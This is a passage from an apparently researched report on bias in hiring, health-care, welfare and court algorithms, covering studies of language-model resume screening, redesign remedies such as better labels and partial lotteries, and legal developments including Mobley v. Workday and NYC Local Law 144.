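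Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, which weakens the evidence for a change between generations. That model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured men in their yes-or-no test but women in another experiment. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes this experiment, in which five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave women 0.45 points more than men. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

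Being Black therefore raised a woman's score by 0.16 points and lowered a man's by 0.30. With equal numbers of men and women, the average racial gap would be only 0.07 points, so an auditor who checked race alone would see less than a quarter of the penalty on Black men. Most of the five models penalised Black men, and four of the five came out in 2024. Gao's finding that later models do not disadvantage Black applicants depends on the test. That finding also comes from one prompt, with one-word answers and reasoning switched off where possible, and such choices mattered a lot in the experiments with company details.

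OpenAI's models went from favouring white names to favouring Black names on the same test in 14 months. American employers showed no comparable change in 25 years of field experiments, so bias in machines is not necessarily more permanent than bias in people.

A rapid correction can also go too far. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' training first pushed the models past neutrality and later brought some of them back, but they could not observe that training. Everyone who uses an overcorrected model is exposed to the same error, so every employer who used Llama 3.1 8B with this prompt would favour Black names by about three points. A government rule can also push every employer too far in the same direction, so machine bias differs from human bias here only in degree. A company can repair the models it runs itself, but copies of an open model such as Llama that customers have already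 downloaded will stay biased until the customers replace them.

### Résumés without names

Many employers hide applicants' names, and doing so removed evaluators' preference for men in the 2024 experiment with tech workers. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether hiding names is enough when a language model screens applicants. They generated 100 nameless résumés for real jobs in Singapore, leaving out jobs that required a particular language. They made 40 versions of each résumé by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a sex and one of four ethnic groups.

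When the researchers asked 18 models to guess the applicants' ethnicity and sex, the models made few errors. In tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the applicants' languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity, and without them the model did no better than chance. It inferred sex from a combination of activities, volunteering and hobbies.

The additions also changed the models' choices. Each version competed against the same résumé without the added section. Versions suggesting a Chinese man generally did best, and those suggesting an Indian applicant generally did worst. The difference in win rate between a model's most and least favoured groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. Some of this difference might be legitimate, since robotics club membership could indicate a useful skill. But when Tan and colleagues tested four models on résumés that differed only in the languages listed, the Chinese version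 won most often in all four. The clues were deliberately stereotypical, so the results show how models can respond to such clues but don't measure how much discrimination occurs in Singapore.

Thirty-two volunteers read some of the same résumés. Once they had seen all the clues, they identified ethnicity perfectly and sex almost perfectly, so the clues are as visible to people as to models. But the volunteers did not choose whom to hire. If recruiters recognised an applicant's ethnicity from these clues and still chose fairly, hiding names would prevent bias in people but not in models, which would be a difference in kind. If recruiters also favoured the Chinese applicants, hiding names would be an inadequate remedy for both.

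An employer can already delete languages and hobbies from applications when they do not matter for the job, but an applicant's dialect and hedging are harder to remove because the applicant's own words are often what the employer wants the model to assess.

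## Redesigning the system instead of correcting its outputs

When a correction such as deleting hobbies from a CV or moving a cutoff is not enough, an institution can redesign the system. The options range from replacing the model to abandoning the system. Smaller changes are worth considering first because larger ones usually cost more and are harder to test.

### Choosing a different model

Retraining on the same records can produce equally accurate models with different gaps between groups, because training is partly random, for example in the order the program reads the cases. Picking the model with the smallest gap is, strictly speaking, a form of debiasing, but of the alternatives to adjusting a model that has already failed, it takes the fewest resources.

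In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured how much a developer could gain this way. They used three public datasets, on lending, employment and mortgages, and three standard training methods. For each combination, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample. The gap in selection rates frequently varied by about 20 per cent between the best model and the worst, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5 per cent. A developer could therefore usually choose the model with the smallest gap and lose little accuracy. The computing for all of the roughly four million models would have cost about $165 at commercial rates.

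Some in the lending industry object that such a search need never end. Hays and colleagues reply with a stopping rule. If training one more model costs *c*, and narrowing the gap by one point is worth *b*, the developer should stop once

expected narrowing from one more model ≤ *c* / *b*

A rough calculation shows why this point tends to come early. After 60 models, the next has about a 1 in 61 chance of beating them all. If the best gap so far is 5 points, the next model can narrow it by at most 5 points, so the average gain from training it is no more than about 5 ÷ 61, or 0.08 points. The published rule applies this reasoning more cautiously, and following it in tests generally meant training tens of models more than necessary. In every combination, the gain from another model had fallen to hundredths of a per cent after about 60.

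The model with the smallest of the 60 measured gaps will probably have a larger gap in use than in the test, because its test result is likely to be partly due to luck. Lenders also often train on hundreds of thousands of records or more, which should make their models more alike and leave less to gain from choosing among them.

A purely numerical test of what counts as a better model can also fail badly. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show this with a deliberately absurd rule that accepts everyone in a lender's old records who repaid, rejects everyone there who did not, and accepts every new applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and accepts new applicants from every group at the same rate, yet no lender could use it. Measuring its accuracy on new applicants would expose the problem, but repayments take years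 to observe, and people whom the lender refused have none. Laufer and colleagues conclude that someone has to judge whether a proposed alternative is reasonable, partly by comparing its complexity with the original's. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) adds that a developer with many models to choose from may have to justify its choice.

Machines have an advantage here because a hospital can train 60 models on the same files and keep the fairest, which it could not do with human admissions panels. But all 60 models learn from the same label. If that label understates one group's needs, even the fairest model will probably understate them too.

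### Changing what the model predicts

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses more support, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. They use commercial risk scores to choose the patients, and the industry estimates that such tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used. A large academic hospital gave the researchers the scores, the data used to calculate them, and the later bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically considered anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile for its programme.

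The model did not use race, but among patients it scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The gap came from the label the developer had trained the model to predict, which was the next year's medical costs. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, so its scores understated how ill Black patients were. The difference in costs was probably due to poorer access to care, less trust in doctors, and doctors' own behaviour.

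Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the damage with a simulation that swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No working model produced the second figure, and none is likely to, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model can only predict.

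They then trained three models of their own on the same patients, changing only the label. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

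Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. But the new group accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which is a drawback if the hospital is trying to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then used existing data to test a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They hoped to build the improvement into a later version of the product.

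Changing what a system predicts counts as redesign, but in this case it took less work than many corrections do. The model for the new label used the same patients, inputs and training method, and Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the change required no special fairness technique. Adjusting the outputs would have worked less well. If the hospital had kept the cost score and lowered the cutoff for Black patients, more of them would have qualified, but they would have been those with the highest predicted costs, not necessarily the sickest, so a very ill person who seldom saw a doctor would still have missed out.

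Whether a new label fixes the problem also depends on what the health system wants. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, the chapter by Barocas and co-authors, raises the possibility that the health system wanted to cut costs, regardless of whose health would benefit most. If so, the original label suited that goal, and the proper objection is to the goal. Such a system would have little reason to keep the new label once outsiders stopped watching.

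The new label is also a proxy. It counts recorded conditions, so an undiagnosed patient looks healthy. The programme should go to the people it would help most, and hospitals assume that these are the people with the greatest needs, but how ill someone is doesn't measure how much they would benefit. Barocas and co-authors similarly argue that, in policing, predicting crimes accurately is different from reducing crime, and that finding out which patrols deter crime would take an experiment.

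A developer can compare labels before paying to collect one at scale. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for this on the health-care case. The method identified the least biased of the same three labels using data from 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the data available. If no better label exists, the developer can reconsider the inputs, an approach that *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explores for the same programmes. Living near a hospital, for instance, might raise a person's medical bills without indicating worse health. Dropping that input would make the model worse at predicting cost but possibly better at predicting illness.

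All of this applies to people too. If administrators had told nurses to enrol the patients with the largest expected bills, the nurses would have overlooked the same patients, and new instructions would have helped.

### Changing what a flag leads to

Criminal courts cannot switch to a better label so easily, because they have arrest records but no equivalent of the medical record. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that critics of risk assessment have concentrated on the wrong remedies: dropping inputs that correlate with race, equalising predictions across races, or rejecting algorithms altogether. Mayson calls these strategies "at best superficial". Any prediction, including a judge's, relies on the past, so in an unequal society all three leave the main problem in place.

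As an alternative, Mayson would start by asking which risks matter. Mayson argues that a risk cannot justify state coercion if officials cannot measure it without racial distortion. If they can measure it reliably, they should respond with support instead of restraint wherever possible. An algorithm could even be valuable if the system used it to decide whom to help.

Suppose a tool wrongly flags 40 per cent of the Black defendants who would have returned to court, and 20 per cent of the white ones. If a flag means 30 days in jail, these Black defendants spend an average of 12 days there and the white defendants six. If a flag instead means text reminders and a free ride to court, the error rates are the same, but the six-day difference disappears, because a wrongly flagged defendant gets a ride they did not need instead of jail.

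This change also reverses which error an auditor should worry about most. When a flag brings help, as in the hospital case, the people the tool misses lose out. A court that switched to support would therefore need to compare false negative rates, and a tool that had looked biased against Black defendants might then look biased against white ones.

This approach has limits. A free ride to court does not stop a defendant who is likely to attack a witness. Support can also turn back into restraint if a court makes treatment compulsory and jails people who miss a session. The argument for support depends partly on whether the help works, so a court would have to test each kind, ideally by offering it to some defendants at random.

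For benefit fraud, Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, suggests intervening earlier still. Given what it costs to run a fraud algorithm properly, Weerts says, it might be better to prevent people from committing fraud in the first place. Weerts wrote a report on fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and discusses it in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview on the university's news site. Fairness methods can measure a gap between men and women, but they cannot establish whether the gap has a good reason, which population to compare it with, or how it affects the women. Requiring equal numbers is not enough either, because a model can meet that requirement in countless ways. For example, an employer could choose the best-qualified women or choose women at random.

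Weerts offers this as a possibility, without evidence that it would work. For welfare applications, prevention could mean a form that the city pre-fills with data it already holds, so that fewer people forget to declare a bank account. That would reduce honest mistakes but do little about deliberate concealment. The form would also help everyone who used it, whether or not a model or a caseworker would have suspected them. A city could test it cheaply by giving it to a random half of its applicants and investigating a sample from each half.

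### Several models, or a lottery

A better label or a gentler response at one employer does little for someone whom every employer rejects. Employers could use different systems, but in résumé simulations by Kim and colleagues, a fifth of applicants still got no interview from any of 20 firms that picked their language models at random. Bommasani and colleagues point out that using separate vendors also prevents an outage at one of them from holding up hiring at thousands of employers.

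Hedden and Raghavan instead suggest combining many algorithms into one that everybody shares. It could perform at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better, because the errors of some would offset those of others. They are unsure whether this is practical. It would also produce a single ranking, so the people ranked lowest would still be ranked lowest everywhere.

A lottery keeps the ranking from fully determining who wins, without requiring different models. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, base their case on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, something a person is owed out of fairness. If two patients need one kidney and their chances of survival are 51 and 49 per cent, both have a claim to it. Always choosing the first ignores the second patient's claim, whereas a weighted draw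 gives that patient a chance. The case for a lottery is much weaker if the chances are 99 and 1 per cent, because most people would think it unfair if the second patient won.

Jain and colleagues therefore propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the highest scorers and draws the rest at random from people near the cutoff. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to five employers, which each offer 250 interviews and use the same ranking. Without a lottery, the same 250 people get every interview and 750 get none. With a partial lottery, each employer interviews the top 125 and draws another 125 from the next 250. Those 250 people each have an even chance with each employer, so only about 3 per cent miss out all five times. The number of people without any interview falls from 750 to about 633, although the employers still hold 1,250 interviews in total.

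A lottery can replace part of the ranking with little loss of accuracy, because the rankings are unreliable to begin with. Jain and colleagues used records of unemployed people in Switzerland to choose who should get help finding work. Of the quarter whom the models ranked highest, only 63 per cent stayed unemployed for at least a year. Drawing half of the places by lottery lowered that rate by just 0.8 per cent. In one set of simulations with at least three decision-makers, randomising enough to lower accuracy by about 2 per cent cut the share of people rejected by all of them by more than 20 per cent.

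Each employer would have to hold its own draw, because if the vendor held one and sent the result to all five, the losers would again be rejected everywhere. A lottery among people near the cutoff also does not help a group that the model wrongly ranks far below it. It does produce some evidence about people the model would have rejected, which helps with the missing records that keep a bias in place, but only for those near the cutoff. Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries in criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant on the evidence and not in competition with others.

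Hedden and Raghavan would question how much the extra interviews are worth. They argue that being considered for a job has little value to someone who doesn't get it, apart from some encouragement and practice, and that the number of jobs is the same. This is a fair objection to counting interviews as if they were jobs, but it is less persuasive when an interview can reveal something the score missed, since the lottery may then change who gets hired.

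Jain and colleagues also reject the idea that human inconsistency already provides a lottery. Judges disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions, but prejudice concentrates the bad outcomes on particular groups. A planned draw can give people chances that match their claims, while nobody controls who benefits from a recruiter's mood. Human institutions can use this remedy too, and some medical schools have admitted students by lottery.

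### Human review and appeal

The evidence for having a person check the machine's decision, a popular remedy, is poor. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors saw the score alongside other information about each patient and then decided who joined the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted illnesses at each level of the score would have produced 26.9 per cent. The new label would therefore have raised the Black share far more than the doctors' review did.

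Results from hiring are mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which employers who followed an algorithm's recommendations found better or less conventional candidates. They also cite a study of one large company in which people who had seen such recommendations discriminated more than people deciding alone. The Danish recruiters who consulted a model's list did slightly better than those who did not, whereas people choosing between similar résumés mostly followed a biased model. Review probably helps when the reviewer has information the model lacks and time to use it. A reviewer who sees only the score and the form it was based on has little basis for disagreeing.

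In an appeal, unlike a routine review, the person affected can supply the missing information. An appeal is therefore the natural remedy for a wrong or missing fact about one person. It requires an official with the authority to change the result, and notice to applicants of what the decision relied on.

Even a thorough hearing can fail if the people holding it trust the software too much. A criminal trial is more careful than any hearing most rejected applicants will get, yet over about 20 years British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud on the basis of faulty software.

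Appeals can also widen a gap between groups. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 good white applicants and 150 of 1,000 good Black ones. Half of the rejected white applicants appeal, but only a fifth of the rejected Black applicants do, perhaps because fewer can spare the time or expect to succeed. If every appeal succeeds, 50 white and 120 Black applicants remain wrongly rejected, and the ratio between the groups grows from 1.5 to 2.4. An institution should record who appeals and why they win. If the same error recurs, it should correct the system for everyone, including those who never appealed.

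### Withdrawing the system

Some systems would be objectionable even if they made no mistakes and treated every group equally. Barocas and co-authors give the example of facial analysis. If a government uses it to oppress people, making it equally accurate for every race does not stop the oppression and may make it more efficient.

Mayson's argument implies a second reason to withdraw a system. If the only available label is badly distorted and the system is used to lock people up or cut off their income, adjusting the system cannot justify using it. The same label might be tolerable in a system that only offers help. An owner who cannot show that the predictions are useful, or who refuses to let anyone check, has a weak case for continuing to use the system, because people bear the risk of harm without evidence of a benefit.

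The work needed to run a system properly can also decide whether it is worth keeping. Weerts reports Amnesty International's view that the Dutch government has so clearly failed to use fraud-detection algorithms properly that it might be better to stop using them. Weerts partly agrees, but thinks such systems should be possible in some cases if the government does them right. That requires lawyers, specialists in the field, data scientists and continual maintenance, and Cursor quotes Weerts as doubting that this is the most efficient way to work.

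The main objection to withdrawing a model is that someone usually still has to make the decision. When Amsterdam gave up its welfare model, applications went back to caseworkers who had their own biases. An employer that drops a screening tool may return to managers who prefer applicants with white-sounding names. Anyone who proposes withdrawal should therefore measure the human process as carefully as the model. An institution that runs both can do this by switching the model off in a randomly chosen half of its offices.

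A city that gives up its model could return to the old process, or it could choose welfare applications for checking at random, which would give honest applicants from every group the same chance of being investigated. Suppose it can carry out 500 checks and 10 per cent of applications contain a serious mistake. Random checks would find about 50 mistakes and investigate 450 people needlessly. A model whose flags were right half the time would find 250 mistakes and investigate 250 people needlessly. Random selection would therefore miss 200 more mistakes and cause 200 more needless investigations, which many people would consider too much to accept for equal treatment. The difference would be far smaller with a model as weak as the one in Amsterdam's pilot.

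An institution can also stop making the decision. A court that stops jailing people before trial for minor offences no longer needs to predict whether they will reoffend, so a biased prediction by a judge or a model can't lead to their detention.

### Whether redesign should come first

Several scholars think engineers and policymakers turn to debiasing too readily. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst and co-authors blame abstraction, the programmer's habit of treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs. A risk tool can look fair if the programmer ignores how judges use its scores, even though the harm depends on that use. Selbst and co-authors also warn against assuming that the best solution must involve technology.

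In *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), Balayn and Gürses argue that European policymakers leave a political problem to technology companies when they treat discrimination as a flaw in data or models. Barocas and co-authors similarly observe that campaigners often attack a system for unequal results because that argument is easier to win, but that many firms find it relatively easy to equalise the results without addressing whether they should use the system.

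Green (2018) described a common assumption that technical guarantees of fairness could make risk assessments neutral. Even some criminal defence organisations said in 2017 that concerns about racial bias "should not be used to deter the use of pretrial risk assessment". Green later called for "substantive" fairness, which means examining the inequalities that produce different risks and the consequences that follow from a prediction. Changing those consequences doesn't alter the theorem that no tool can equalise every error measure when base rates differ, but the choice between measures matters less if a flag no longer leads to jail.

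Decisions can also cause harm collectively even when no single prediction looks unfair. Ferrara gives the example of a route-planning system that improves traffic across a city but steers all the foot traffic away from one neighbourhood's shops. An audit of how well it served each traveller would not detect the damage to the shopkeepers.

The critics are right that a correction can leave the main problem untouched, but redesign also has weaknesses. Calls to address social inequality can be too vague for a hospital to act on. Larger reforms are slow, and a court that waits years for new bail laws will keep using its existing tool or its existing judges. The effects of these reforms are also hard to verify. Anyone with the data can calculate the gap before and after engineers adjust a cutoff, but a city that changes its forms, staff and checks all at once may never learn which change helped.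 A company could also announce a "redesign" that nobody can evaluate.

These objections apply to some redesigns more than others. The health-care label was quick to change, and the effect was as easy to measure as that of any correction. A change in how an institution responds to predictions is harder to evaluate, but a court can count the days that people spend in jail. Institutions can make their goals less vague by stating in advance which harm a change should reduce, then measuring that harm instead of the model's errors. They can also correct a system temporarily while they redesign it, as long as they do not use the correction as an excuse to stop redesigning.

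Machine discrimination is not different in kind just because it requires redesign. Apart from retraining, each of these changes would also work on a human process with the same fault. The most likely difference is in adding more deciders, which would help less with machines if language models from different companies turn out to be less independent than recruiters from different firms.

The table lists the smallest change that is likely to cure each fault, and the evidence that would show it had worked.

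| Fault | Least change likely to cure it | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen model has a larger group gap than equally accurate ones | Train several dozen models and keep the one with the smallest gap | A smaller gap among new applicants, with similar accuracy |
| The label understates one group's need or merit | Predict a better measure of what the institution wants | Equal need or merit at equal scores, judged by a separate measure |
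| The prediction is useful, but the response harms people | Offer support instead of restraint | Less harm to people wrongly flagged, with no rise in the outcome feared |
| People make avoidable mistakes that lead to investigations | Simplify the rules or forms | Fewer mistakes in a random sample of applications |
| Every decider rejects the same people | Use models with different errors, or separate lotteries near the cutoff | Fewer people rejected everywhere |
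| The file has a wrong or missing fact about one person | Allow an appeal to someone who can change the decision | Corrected decisions, with similar access to appeal across groups |
| The purpose is unjustified, or no label is sound enough for coercion | Withdraw the system and restrict or drop the decision it served | Less harm than before, including harm from any human replacement |

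## What the law can order, and against whom

A hospital that finds a flaw in its risk score can fix it voluntarily, but a rejected job applicant may need a court to order the employer to fix a flaw. Most of the laws such an applicant could use predate machine learning and forbid employers to discriminate by any means. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had exposed the rule by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview, much as Collier had changed two entries on a screen at St George's. The company settled for $365,000 the next year.

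That was disparate treatment under a rule that someone had written. A learned model usually has no such rule, so most claims against one rely on disparate impact. It is mostly private plaintiffs who are testing those claims. According to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had never brought its own case against an employer's use of AI, even before the government turned against disparate-impact claims in 2025.

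### How a model fits each step of a claim

A plaintiff must first identify a specific practice, which can be hard when people make the decisions. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together, largely because local managers had set pay and promotions at their own discretion, which left no common practice to challenge. The Court accepted that a biased test given to every applicant would be a common practice. A model that scores every applicant resembles such a test, so the practice should be easier to identify, unless each employer has configured the model differently.

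The plaintiff must then show that the practice caused a significant disparity, which requires a suitable comparison group. US guidance is to analyze each job separately, because totals across jobs can hide gaps, but a single job may have too few applicants. Suppose an employer interviews six of 20 men and four of 20 women. The ten-point gap is smaller than the standard error of about 14 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If 100 employers use the same model and each gets the same result, the gap is still ten points, but the standard error falls to 1.4. The pooled data would be very strong evidence of a disparity, but no single employer has all of it.

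The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that many models would pass this test, because training selects whatever predicts the chosen outcome. For example, an employer could show that its model accurately predicts total sales. The plaintiff would have to argue that total sales is the wrong outcome to predict because it penalises part-time staff, and courts have little experience of judging such choices.

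Finally, the plaintiff can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. It is hard to prove how a manager would have chosen under another rule, but a developer can train several dozen alternative models and compare them. However, the plaintiff has to prove that such an alternative exists, and the defendant has the data, so whether this is easier to prove for a model than for a manager depends on what the court makes the defendant disclose.

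### Ten employers who each pass

These steps examine one employer at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up across employers. Suppose ten employers each accept 50 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants. Each employer's impact ratio is 0.9, well above the warning line. If the employers decide independently, all ten will reject about 1 in 1,000 white applicants and 2.5 in 1,000 Black applicants. If they share a score and a cutoff, all ten will reject 500 in 1,000 white applicants and 550 in 1,000 Black applicants.

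The gap in total exclusion has grown from 1.5 people per 1,000 to 50, although each employer's figures have not changed. The 500 white applicants have no claim of racial discrimination, however arbitrary the score. The law also has no general rule against systemic rejection.

Making the vendor liable would partly help, since one order could change the model for all its customers. It would help less where different vendors' models happen to reject the same people.

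### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, a supplier of personnel software, in what has become the leading test of vendor liability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and had been rejected every time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes an application he sent at 12:55 a.m. that the employer rejected by 1:50. His résumé listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so a model could have inferred his race and age.

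Workday argued that the discrimination statutes did not cover a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin disagreed, because the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. On her reading, a vendor is an agent if employers hand it one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting candidates. A company that sells a spreadsheet is not an agent, even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, because the employer alone makes the choice. She found nothing in the statutes or earlier cases that distinguishes delegating a job to software from delegating it to a person.

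At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer that didn't know could not be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable unless agents could be. An outside recruitment firm could deceive its clients in the same way, so this gap is not unique to machines.

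Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed. In an ordinary case, she reasoned, one employer might reject more than 100 qualified applicants like Mobley. Here, many employers had rejected one applicant, and all of them used Workday.

That was enough to start a case but would be weak proof at trial. In 2024 employers made more than 27 million offers on 356 million applications through Workday, or about 7.6 per cent, according to plaintiffs' figures reported in Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). If each application independently had that chance of success, only about one person in 2,700 would get no offer from 100 applications. With a 3 per cent chance each time, about one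 in 21 would get none. A long run of rejections can therefore come from a poor fit or strong competition as well as from discrimination.

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim. This stage requires only substantial allegations that the applicants faced a common policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Lin thought the applicants could address together whether Workday's system disadvantages older people, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. Workday speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination is no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

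The 2026 rulings were mixed. On 1 June the court held that attorney-client privilege covered Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs lost access to it, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. This weakens the argument that discrimination by machines is easier to prove, because a company can test its model through its lawyers and keep the results from the people who say it harmed them. Privilege does not usually protect the underlying facts, so plaintiffs may still be able to run their own tests, but they must first get suitable data.

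Three weeks later Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state, since Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Under that law a vendor is responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood. She also allowed a claim that the software can penalise proxies for disability to proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in someone's employment history as an example.

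Workday's best legal argument may be that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants, as opposed to employees, bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have held this. Lin let applicants bring such claims, and on 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. A higher court could still reverse her after a final judgment.

The plaintiffs asked in September for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November, and also asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of these people, and that two different companies built the three disputed features, which each customer switches on and configures.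 It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used at least one of these features as from nearly 500 that used none of them.

Comparing employers is a good idea, but Workday's comparison proves little because people join such a lawsuit after employers have rejected them, so their experiences will look similar everywhere. A more informative test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the same employers before and after a feature was switched on. The data disclosed so far do not include age, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse it, but graduation years could serve as a rough substitute. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

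### Federal retreat, state rules and a European delay

The federal government supported Mobley but has since changed sides on disparate impact. In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief that relied on its guidance about AI in hiring, and it later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law (Executive Order 14281). The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026 and found the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, according to a department press release. That autumn the EEOC proposed withdrawing its hiring guidelines.

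The office would make each step of a claim harder. As Knappenberger reports, an employer would only need to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. A plaintiff would have to rule out external causes of the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative. The model trained on total sales would almost certainly survive, since predicting sales helps a shop. A model that penalises a postcode because past discrimination left its residents poorer might also survive, as the employer could attribute the disparity to that past discrimination.

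This opinion does not bind courts, however, and it leaves the statute unchanged, as Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ called the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional* says that employees can still sue, but that the EEOC had already stopped bringing disparate impact cases. The immediate effect is that applicants lose a public enforcer that could investigate an employer without waiting for one of them to find a lawyer and pay for experts.

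New York City has tried disclosure instead. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, including combinations of the two, but not by age. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant could then use the figure in a lawsuit.

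Few employers have published audits or notices to applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The rate of compliance is unknown, because an employer that decides its tool does not replace or substantially assist human judgement need not publish an audit. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the state comptroller's auditors reported in December 2025 that they had found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation can accrue daily, but it does little to deter employers if the city does not detect violations.

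Other states regulate the decision more directly. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). This probably changes less than it seems to, because employers already could not escape federal law by delegating hiring. Colorado's 2024 law originally required both developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which would have covered vendors without any argument about whether they were employers' agents. The legislature postponed the law and in 2026 replaced that duty with narrower ones that apply from January 2027, mainly to notify people, explain adverse decisions and offer human review.

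The European Union's AI Act also places duties on the vendors and users of systems it classes as high-risk, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Vendors must examine training data for bias, document their systems and design them so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use the systems must monitor them in operation. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for these uses. Until then, Europeans can still rely on older laws against direct and indirect discrimination.

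### Damages, supervision and deletion

When a manager discriminates on purpose, an American court can order the employer to pay for lost wages and distress, and settlements often add training. Under Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, plaintiffs who prove only disparate impact can get back pay and changes to the practice, but not punitive damages or damages for distress. This limit applies to both written exams and learned models, but it matters more for models because plaintiffs will rarely be able to prove that anyone intended the bias.

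Courts can also supervise an institution. In 2009 a federal judge found that New York City's written exams for firefighters had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. The court made the city replace the exam, later appointed a monitor to oversee recruitment, and approved a settlement of about $98 million in 2014. A judge could similarly forbid the use of a hiring model, order a new training label, and appoint someone to check the results among later applicants.

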